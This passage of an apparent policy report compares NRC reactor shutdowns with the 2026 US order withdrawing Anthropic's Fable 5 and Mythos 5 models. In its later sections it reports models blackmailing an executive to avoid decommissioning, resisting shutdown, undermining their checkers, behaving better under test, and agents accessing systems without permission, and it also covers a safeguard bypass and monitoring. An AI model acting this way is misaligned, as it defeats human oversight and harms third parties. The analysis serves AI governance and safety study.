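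Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman since January 2026, rejects the idea that the agency has given up its autonomy. "Independence does not mean isolation", he said in June (Acharya, 2026). Nieh said the NRC agreed with the administration about speeding up licensing but was not compromising safety. The NRC could agree about speed and still judge safety independently. The real test would be a case in which the NRC wanted to stop a reactor that the White House wanted to keep running. No such case had become public by December 2026.

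The rewrite is behind schedule. Executive Order 14300 set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules, but Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that Nieh said in September the work would continue "well into next year". August (2026) reported in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* that Democrats won control of Congress in November and will chair the committees that oversee the NRC from January. They can demand answers to letters like Murray and Kaptur's, but they might not reverse the changes, because support for nuclear power crosses party lines. Neither executive order changed the Atomic Energy Act, so the NRC has the same legal power to stop a reactor as it had in 1987.

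### Too lenient or too cautious?

The Union of Concerned Scientists has long argued that the NRC defers too much to operators. Three cases support this well: the six years of warnings at Peach Bottom, the faults that built up at Millstone, and the order that Collins dropped. Most of this evidence predates the reforms of the 2000s. San Onofre is a more recent example of the NRC trusting an operator too much, but the flood defences at Fort Calhoun are evidence against the claim.

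Guerra and Khlaaf wrote *Fission for Algorithms* for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put regulators under unprecedented pressure to loosen safety standards. Some AI companies are also investing in the firms that would supply their nuclear power, which creates a conflict of interest. Guerra and Khlaaf object that politicians are using an AI arms race to justify weaker oversight. Their evidence concerns licensing, radiation limits and the 2025 orders, so it supports concern about the NRC's independence more than the conclusion that the NRC now tolerates dangerous plants. If they are right, AI companies are already helping to weaken the authority that can shut down reactors, and might one day be subject to a similar authority themselves.

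In Executive Order 14300, the White House accused the NRC of the opposite fault, trying to protect Americans from remote risks without regard to the harm of having less nuclear power. Its main evidence was that 133 of the reactors the United States approved between 1954 and 1978 were completed, while only two of those approved since then had entered commercial operation. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) makes a narrower case for reform. It argues that rules written for large water-cooled reactors may not suit new designs, and may even be insufficient for them.

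The number of reactors is weaker evidence than it seems. Since 2012 the NRC has licensed 14 large reactors under its newer, combined procedure, but their owners have finished only two. High construction costs, cheap natural gas and slow growth in demand for electricity stopped the other 12, even though the NRC had approved them. Strict regulation probably added to the construction costs.

Recent permits are better evidence that the NRC used to be slower than necessary. On 9 November 2026 it approved construction of a four-reactor plant in Texas after a review scheduled for 18 months, and its staff had finished the safety review a month early. The plant was the third advanced reactor project the NRC had approved for construction that year. It will not be clear whether the faster reviews are as thorough until the plants have run for some time.

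The NRC can be slow both to license new reactors and to stop old ones when it waits for more evidence. A company that wants to build a reactor must first convince the NRC that it will be safe, so unanswered questions delay the project. Once a plant is running and meets the rules, the NRC presumes that it is safe, so it can keep running while questions remain unanswered. Waiting helped Davis-Besse's operator in 2001 but hurt Edison in 2013, because Edison's reactors were already shut down.

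Faster licensing would not correct the NRC's reluctance to shut down operating plants, and it could require the agency to decide more often whether to order a shutdown. New designs have little operating history, so estimates of their risk will be less certain than those for Davis-Besse were. The 2020 version of LIC-504 excludes questions about the design of advanced reactors.

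## How does the 2026 US order against two AI models compare with the nuclear cases?

The closest AI counterpart to an NRC shutdown order came in June 2026, when the US government forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Both used the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Mythos 5 was better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was open to the public, but smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and blocked requests that might help with a cyberattack.

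### From a warning to an order in one day

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without describing the threat. Anthropic left them running.

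At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company, "until further notice", to get a government licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Americans were still allowed to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both from everyone. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

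Anthropic complied but objected publicly the same night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the method had turned up a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Testers including the US government had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release, and none had found a universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

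The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) also gives the government's side in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official called the export controls "a last resort", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

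*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 June, reported that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness. This was more serious than anything the company had described on 12 June, but all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including several much weaker ones. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

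The two sides disagreed mainly about how much a narrow bypass proves. If the bypass gave people only what they could already get from other models, withdrawing Fable protected nobody from it. But officials could reasonably fear that someone who had found a narrow bypass would soon find a broader one and reach the full abilities of Mythos. Anthropic itself thought that somebody would probably find a universal bypass eventually. A test of how far Amazon's method could be extended would have helped settle this, but the government published none.

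### Four reported reasons

The public learned the order's wording when Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. In it, Lutnick cited a risk that foreign military intelligence services would get hold of the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that he did not say which military uses he had in mind.

Officials and journalists gave other reasons. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions both Amazon's bypass and a fear that people in China had gained unauthorised access. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official also said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks.

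Each of these reasons would need a different remedy. A better classifier could block Amazon's method, but it would not strengthen the government's computers. Keeping out Chinese users would require better identity checks. Nobody outside the government could judge when it was safe to lift the order without knowing which danger the order was meant to prevent.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about this on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, who had evaluated it, and whether other public models had the same abilities. They also asked what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

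### How the models came back

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. He wrote that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable but returned first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July.

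In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for the order looks weaker, but this is Anthropic's account of what the testers concluded.

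Beyond the bypass itself, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models, report serious bypasses quickly and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the President had signed an executive order that disclaimed any power to require such approval.

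### Can export law stop an AI model?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department immediately require a single company to get an export licence, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. An earlier legal memorandum, *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, ranked export controls among the most promising existing powers over AI, but concluded that a full licensing system would almost certainly need a new law.

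The main legal doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user receives only answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the developer's servers. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House had also passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the law did not already cover it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, to bar foreigners of every nationality.

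Rozenshtein called the order's legal basis plausible on 15 June, before the letter was public. After reading the letter, Harvard Law Review called the basis "novel and uncertain". A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought that Anthropic would plausibly have won a challenge to the order but was in no position to bring one. Mowshowitz also thought that the White House needs an emergency power to take a model offline if it has a good reason, and that Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable when asked.

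### The four cases compared

| | Peach Bottom, 1987 | Millstone, 1995–1999 | Davis-Besse, 2001 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Order under the Atomic Energy Act | No order to stop; a confirmatory order controlled the restart | Draft order under the Atomic Energy Act, never issued | Export control law |
| Trigger | A confidential tip about sleeping operators | A planned refuelling, then faults at the other two units | Cracks at similar plants | Amazon's report of a bypass |
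| Evidence | Interviews with many witnesses | The company's own findings, NRC inspections and an employee's complaints | Leaks at all six sister reactors, weighed against a risk estimate | Amazon's report, which Anthropic disputed |
| Published reasons | Findings set out in the order | Faults and failings set out in letters and orders | No full explanation until a year later | A general risk cited in a letter that Bloomberg published |
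| Time to comply | 36 hours | None needed; the reactors were already down | About a month, under the draft | None; users lost access within five hours |
| Chance to contest | A hearing after the order took effect | Given up when the company consented | Weeks of argument before any order | A licence application and private talks |
| Condition for restart | An approved plan, inspections and a vote by the commissioners | Independent checks of repairs and a vote by the commissioners | Under the draft, an inspection that satisfied the NRC staff | None published; in practice, a new classifier and promises to the government |
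| Length of the stop | About 26 months for Unit 2 and 32 for Unit 3, from the order | About 26 months for Unit 3 and 38 for Unit 2, until approval; Unit 1 never restarted | None ordered; the reactor ran 47 days past the NRC's deadline | 14 days for some Mythos users, 19 for Fable |

The NRC moved quickly at Peach Bottom, issuing its order a week after the tip, but Lutnick took less than a day from Amazon's call. The NRC could wait that long because it had inspectors in the control room. Commerce had no comparable monitoring of Fable's users, and a bypass can spread online within minutes, so there was a reasonable argument for stopping first and investigating afterwards.

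Urgency does not explain why the government published so little. Stello set out his findings in the order that shut Peach Bottom down, and Lutnick had 18 days to do the same. He could have said what he feared, who had tested the model and what Anthropic had to fix, even though some details of a cyberattack method would have to stay secret.

In 2001 the NRC dropped its order for Davis-Besse despite strong evidence of a leak, while in 2026 Commerce issued an order on evidence that looks weak from what is now public. In both cases officials did not record their reasons where others could check them, leaving their motives open to suspicion. The suspicion concerned money at Davis-Besse and politics in the Fable case, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said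 it was hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked.

An official told Axios that the government singled out Anthropic because no other company's model had reached the level of Mythos. The quick restoration is also evidence against a plan to crush the company. Officials may still have given Anthropic less benefit of the doubt than they would have given a company they liked.

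Anthropic had to argue its case to the administration that had stopped its models. When someone challenges an immediately effective NRC order, a ruling is expected in about 15 days. On that timetable, a challenge filed on the night of 12 June would have been due for a ruling around 27 June, three days before Commerce lifted the controls. An NRC-style hearing could therefore have ended the shutdown sooner, though the models would have stayed offline until the ruling.

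The order also affected another developer, OpenAI, which was not subject to it. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. OpenAI complied under protest, Perez writes, and released the model generally in July. Dominion Energy had similarly shut two reactors early in 2001 under the threat of an NRC order. One person told Axios that the Anthropic order had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House.

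### Who can legally stop a model now?

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which preceded the June letter, gives nobody the power to stop a model. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the President disclaimed any mandatory licensing or advance approval of AI models in section 3(c). The order instead called for a voluntary framework for reviewing them. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme without a plausible basis in statute. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required a licence for two models under export law.

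The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". Protect Democracy, a legal advocacy group, is suing for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered or who had seen it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A developer therefore can't look up what would make the government object to its next model, whereas a reactor operator can read the reactor's technical specifications.

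The European Union's AI Act includes a power written for AI models. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers legally binding, much as the NRC does with a confirmatory order. These powers began to apply in August 2026. The Act will also require high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or a similar procedure.

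In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act was still a bill in October, and it might not have covered the June case even if it had been law. Nobody had publicly reported that Fable had caused any of the serious incidents the bill lists.

Perez surveyed forty laws and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system could run again. Perez notes that Fable and Mythos returned in stages, depending on evidence, and that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of return. The NRC had a similar gap until it adopted its restart guidelines in 1990.

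### How often does anybody stop a harmful system?

Perez found that nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of AI incidents. The study began with about 1,400 reported cases of harm. Two language models from different companies independently classified each incident under rules Perez had fixed in advance, and 1,213 remained in the analysis.

Fixing the rules in advance made it harder to adjust them to fit a preferred result, and using two models reduced the influence of either model's quirks. The models may still make the same mistakes, since developers train them on much of the same text. They also relied on the incident reports, which might not mention a system that a company quietly withdrew after the news coverage ended. In that case, the study would count too few stops.

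The sample includes only incidents that did harm and came to someone's attention, so it probably omits systems that their developers stopped in time. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often people stop dangerous AI systems in general. Lochbaum's count of year-long reactor outages has the same selection bias.

Perez's explanation of the missing stops is less certain than the count. Whether somebody stopped a system is usually a matter of fact, but explaining why nobody did requires judging whether they could have, and whether they lacked the legal authority or the technical means. An investigator can interview the people involved, as the NRC's did at Peach Bottom, but a language model classifying a short report has to infer the answer.

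## Where does the comparison between reactors and AI models break down?

When the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down, everyone knew which machine had to stop, and inspectors at the plant could see that it had. With an AI model, it is harder to identify what has to stop and to confirm that it has. Some differences between AI models and reactors weaken the nuclear precedent, but others strengthen the case for an outside authority.

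### One machine or many copies

A developer runs many copies of a model at once, often in other companies' data centres. The copies share the same weights, which are only a file. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills one terabyte, so a thief could carry it away on a portable drive. If the developer has published the weights for download, no order to the developer can recover the copies that others have downloaded.

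A model that stays on its developer's servers can be quicker to stop than a reactor. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its users in less than five hours, while Peach Bottom's operators needed about twelve hours to bring Unit 3 to cold shutdown. But outsiders could see only that the public had lost access. Lutnick's order barred foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could legally have kept using the model.

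A company's own use of its AI models may be more dangerous than its customers' use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) discusses misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer did not intend. For kinds of misalignment that it knows about or that appear only in certain situations, Anthropic thinks its own use is more likely than customers' use to lead to catastrophic harm. The company also has a model called Model 2 that it has not released and does not plan to, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An order that ended only public access would not affect Model 2.

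Agents complicate the comparison further. An agent is a model connected to tools such as a web browser, an e-mail account or a company's files, so it can act as well as answer. Perez lists AI agents last among four types of system, each hard to stop for a different reason.

| Type of stop | Perez's example | What makes stopping hard | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | An escalator | Very little, if somebody presses the button | Anyone nearby |
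| Sequenced | A chemical plant | A sudden halt can release the heat, pressure or chemicals it was meant to contain | Trained operators, or a regulator or court |
| Networked | A railway | Stopping one train affects the others on the line | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers respond |
| Agentic | AI agents | Activity may continue elsewhere, and the system may work around the stop | Developers, customers and computing companies, each for a part of the system |

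Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction in seconds, but the cooling pumps have to keep running because the fuel stays hot. An AI agent can also leave work behind when it stops, including scheduled tasks and instructions it has already sent to other programs. Someone has to find and cancel each of these, and cancelling them does not reverse a payment or restore a deleted file.

Perez points out that a model cannot do any of this alone. If someone asks it to send an e-mail, it produces only a request, and an ordinary program with access to the e-mail account carries it out. Anyone who controls that program can cut the connection or cancel the password, whatever the model produces. But many companies hold these controls. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose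 they were.

A remote off switch can also give attackers a way in. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over administrator rights because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the plant's emergency shutdown system. The NRC delivered the Peach Bottom order by hand, to people who could check where it came from.

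One instruction to one operator was enough to stop a reactor, so the nuclear cases are a poor guide to writing an order against an AI system. They are still relevant to whether an authority to issue such orders should exist. If no single company can stop every part of an AI system, there is a stronger case for a public body that can give orders to every company involved.

### Fewer measurements, and the developer holds most of them

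The NRC's estimate of the risk at Davis-Besse was about 110 times too low, even though its staff had licence limits, records of leaks at sister plants and decades of research on how equipment fails. An AI regulator would start with much less to work from. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of their models' behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works for the evaluation group METR, also finds companies' claims about risk too general for anyone to confirm or disprove.

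Anthropic's report is more detailed than most such claims, but it states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. The company argues that its models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, widespread misalignment it has not detected is "very unlikely". It rates the overall risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from very low in February 2026. A number might have been false precision, since nobody has the data to calculate one. But without a number, nobody can check the rating for arithmetic mistakes, as GAO's advisers could when NRC staff turned 7 in a million into 5 in a million.

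In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards or training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

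If they are right, Anthropic's conclusion will become less reliable as its models improve, even if the company changes nothing else. A reactor's safety case can also go out of date, but Millstone's did so over many years, while Anthropic's rating went from very low to low in six months.

The review was also limited in ways that an NRC inspection is not. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the text, though it removed nothing. At Millstone, NRC inspectors examined the plant themselves, and the company could not restart it without the NRC's approval.

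METR had much better access for two assessments it published on 5 November, but it still could not say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns the danger that AI could take over AI research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By contrast, when a reactor's emergency pump fails, everyone can see that the time limit in the licence has started to run.

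Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it disclosed the removal. Much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so another reviewer might have reached a different conclusion.

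Outside review can have some effect without legal power. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. But a company that controls the reviewer's access and the redactions can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

Developers hold most of the evidence about their models, which is a strong argument for giving an outside body the legal right to see it. The argument for letting that body stop a model is weaker, because officials who cannot interpret the evidence may stop the wrong one. The precedent is also weaker because much of the NRC's work depends on technical specifications, and without agreed measures of misalignment, nobody could yet write equally clear ones for AI.

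### AI as evidence in its own case

A reactor does not try to influence the people who decide whether to shut it down. At Davis-Besse, FirstEnergy's employees tried to influence that decision, and some of what they told the NRC was false. A regulator of AI would face a company with the same motives and a system that might itself distort the evidence.

In one experiment Perez describes, Anthropic researchers placed leading models in a simulated company and threatened to decommission them, and the models blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96% of runs. Perez also describes exercises in which models undermined the people checking their work, and succeeded partly because those people became inattentive and trusting. Telling a model to accept shutdown does not reliably prevent resistance. When researchers moved that instruction from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions,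 which are supposed to carry more weight, most models became more likely to resist.

These experiments were artificial, but they matter to a regulator because a model that can recognise a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Perez also warns that a more capable system might misbehave only when it is unlikely to be caught. In that case, a year without incidents would no longer be good evidence of safety. The cracks at Oconee were a useful warning about Davis-Besse because being inspected does not change how metal cracks.

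Developers already rely on AI to investigate AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet.

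Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did. The search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic noticed this in August while gathering records for METR, and found the fourth case in that set. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

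Nothing suggests that Claude concealed anything. The first search seems to have failed because it did not cover all the relevant records. But Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models, and if the reviewer shares a blind spot with those models, it could miss the same things they did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment for its models. That review may catch mistakes, but it cannot count as an independent opinion.

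People could not easily have read the 9.2 million transcripts instead. At an illustrative five minutes each, that would take about 770,000 hours, slightly more than Northeast Utilities' staff spent reviewing Millstone 3 during its two-year shutdown. A regulator that wanted an answer within days would need AI too. It could use another developer's model, though that model might make similar mistakes. It could also rely more on mechanical records that the model under investigation could not alter, such as logs of network connections, as investigators at Peach Bottom did with the control room's entry log.

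An AI model might behave differently because it is being inspected, and this difference from reactors weakens the precedent most. The NRC had trouble with operators that misled it and with faults that nobody had noticed, but never with a machine that might change its behavior under inspection. An outside authority would help with the developer's conflict of interest, but it would help with this problem only if it had evidence that the model could not influence.

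### Who loses when the system stops

When a reactor shuts down, other power stations can usually replace its electricity, because grid operators keep capacity in reserve for the sudden loss of a large plant. An early shutdown at Davis-Besse would have cost FirstEnergy money, but most of its customers probably would not have noticed.

Customers of a stopped AI model may have to rewrite and retest their software before they can rely on another model, because it will respond differently. Some customers may also be protecting other people, as the organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 in June were.

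The NRC treats shutdowns that could themselves endanger the public as exceptions, which need the commissioners' approval in advance. For widely used AI models, such shutdowns could be the norm. The NRC also treats the consequences of a shutdown mainly as the operator's problem, an approach that is therefore hard to transfer to AI.

A shutdown also affects competition differently. A utility with a stopped reactor loses money, but its rivals do not gain a lasting technical lead. AI developers believe that such a lead matters a great deal. Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. In a reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company can raise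 safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it stays at the frontier. By that reasoning, a company that cares about safety has an extra reason not to stop.

Some developers say they want to slow down together. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to pace the development of automated AI research, according to Perez. In September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's proposal for evaluators inside the companies and coordinated checks as models became more capable. These proposals concern how fast companies develop new models, not who may stop one already running. But they suggest that competition keeps each company from slowing down alone, which strengthens the case for a public authority over all of them.

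A national authority could not bind foreign developers, so an American regulator might have to stop a model knowing that a Chinese company could catch up in the meantime. The NRC never had to consider whether closing Peach Bottom would help a foreign reactor. Hatz describes research suggesting that races are particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Hatz also describes an argument that the major powers are unlikely to agree on limits until they share an understanding of what stability would mean for AI.

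The risk that a rival will catch up during a shutdown is a real limit on the precedent, but a regulator should be suspicious when a developer uses it to argue against a particular order. Any developer could make that argument about any shutdown, whether or not a rival was close behind. FirstEnergy similarly warned about Ohio's winter electricity supply when it wanted to keep its reactor running.

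### How long the regulator can take

Nearly four months passed between the NRC's bulletin about cracked nozzles and Collins's decision to let Davis-Besse keep running. The NRC could take that long because cracks grow over months, but an AI agent can do its damage before anyone has time to discuss a response. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations.

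Reactors can also fail within seconds, so their automatic shutdowns do not wait for anyone's decision. Something similar may work for some AI failures. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught about 95% of an agent's violations, with an average warning of nearly four steps. An agent may take those steps before an official can read the alert, so the monitor would have to stop the agent automatically.

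Automatic limits catch only failures that somebody anticipated, as they did at nuclear plants. Many other decisions about AI leave time for deliberation, including whether to release a model, whether a safeguard is good enough and whether to restart a stopped model. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* on 14 August about models it had as of 15 July, so even its own formal assessment was a month out of date. AI's speed makes orders drafted during an emergency less useful, but the NRC's methods for setting limits in advance and controlling restarts are still as relevant.

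### The critics' best case

Critics can accept that the NRC sometimes used its power well and still argue that it is a weak precedent for AI. The agency regulates about a hundred reactors that all do the same thing. It knows who owns them, and its engineers agree with the industry's about the physics. It can usually reduce a safety question to whether the fuel will stay cool. AI is a general-purpose technology, as critics cited by Hatz point out, and experts disagree about which of its dangers are real. The same model may write school lesson plans and find flaws in a bank's software, so shutting it down over one danger also ends thousands of harmless uses.

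On this view, the precedent could do harm because Congress might create an agency that looks like the NRC, with the power to order shutdowns, and the public might feel protected even though officials had no sound way to tell when to use that power. Hatz correctly answers that finding out where a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson, but in doing so concedes much of the critics' point.

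The most instructive parts of the record concern the conduct of officials, which did not depend on nuclear technology. At Davis-Besse, NRC staff looked for more proof than the law required, considered the company's costs while judging safety, accepted promises without checking what they meant, and kept almost no record of their reasons. People show similar reluctance to stop much simpler technology. In February 2026, riders at a station near Boston walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before an employee stopped it, although a marked stop button was beside them. Perez also cites a finding that airline pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, even though the rules require them to do so and try again.

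This reply works better for the NRC's failures than for its successes. Officials anywhere can wait too long or trust a company too much. But the NRC acted quickly at Peach Bottom partly because it could put inspectors in the control room, and it was strict at Millstone because the reactors were already shut down. An AI authority would not automatically have either advantage.

Pressure may also push officials to act quickly rather than delay. At Davis-Besse the operator wanted to keep running, and NRC staff heard its arguments for weeks. In June 2026 officials heard first from Amazon and other companies, and they issued an order against Anthropic within a day. The nuclear cases are good evidence of how a regulator behaves when it hears mostly from the operator, but much weaker evidence of how it behaves when it hears mostly from the operator's competitors.

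## Which rules for an AI shutdown authority do the cases support?

Most of the NRC's mistakes had little to do with reactors, so Congress could guard against them in a law on AI. The table lists seven candidate rules. Some already appear in laws or published proposals, including a proposal by Perez that draws mainly on escalators, chemical plants and railways. The others are inferences from the nuclear cases.

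| Rule | Main episode behind it | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Set the grounds for a stop, and the standard of proof, in advance | Davis-Besse, where staff had no guidance and some wanted proof of a leak | Published proposals, for reactors and for AI |
| Make the developer justify running on once a defined warning appears | Davis-Besse, where the NRC ended up trying to justify its own deadline | Inference |
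| Treat the restart as a separate decision | Millstone, where the NRC was strictest once the reactors were down | Published proposal for restart conditions; the separate power is an inference |
| Have outsiders whom the regulator approves check the developer's work | Millstone, where the NRC vetted the company's contractor | Published proposals |
| Protect insiders who report dangers | The tip at Peach Bottom and Galatis's complaint at Millstone | Existing state laws on AI |
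| Publish reasons by a deadline | Davis-Besse, where the full explanation came a year late | Published proposal for reasons; the deadline is an inference |
| Have staff who did not negotiate a late concession review it in writing | Davis-Besse, where a promised extra operator did not exist | Inference |

### When to stop, and who must prove what

Some NRC staff believed in 2001 that they needed direct proof of a leak, although the law required much less. An AI law could prevent this mistake by stating the standard of proof. One workable standard would be reasonable grounds to suspect a listed danger, such as a model evading its developer's monitoring. Officials would not have to show that the danger was more likely than not. NRC staff do not have to show this either when they defend an order that takes effect immediately.

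Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, warn that specific rules for AI can quickly become outdated and can encourage box-ticking. They would start with broad principles, closely supervise how developers follow them, and add specific rules as regulators learn. Cotra worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because the companies make few claims that anyone could check.

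Both objections are stronger against fixed test scores than against a fixed standard of proof. A score that indicates danger in one generation of models may mean little in the next, but officials can apply "reasonable grounds to suspect" to any generation. The NRC's later guideline of 1 in 1,000 per year also shows the weakness of a numerical trigger, since by the staff's estimate it would not have shut down Davis-Besse. Congress could therefore write the standard of proof into law and let the authority revise the list of warnings every year.

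Once a listed warning appears, the developer should have to justify keeping the model running. The NRC's 2001 bulletin asked operators to justify keeping their reactors running, but by November NRC staff were struggling to explain why Davis-Besse would be unsafe after 31 December. According to Perez, OpenAI applied a similar test to itself in August 2026. It could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability, so it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, while other development continued.

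This duty should cover only the particular warning. Developers will object that nobody can prove a model safe, and a duty to prove safety in general would amount to a ban. FirstEnergy had to show only that its reactor's nozzles were sound.

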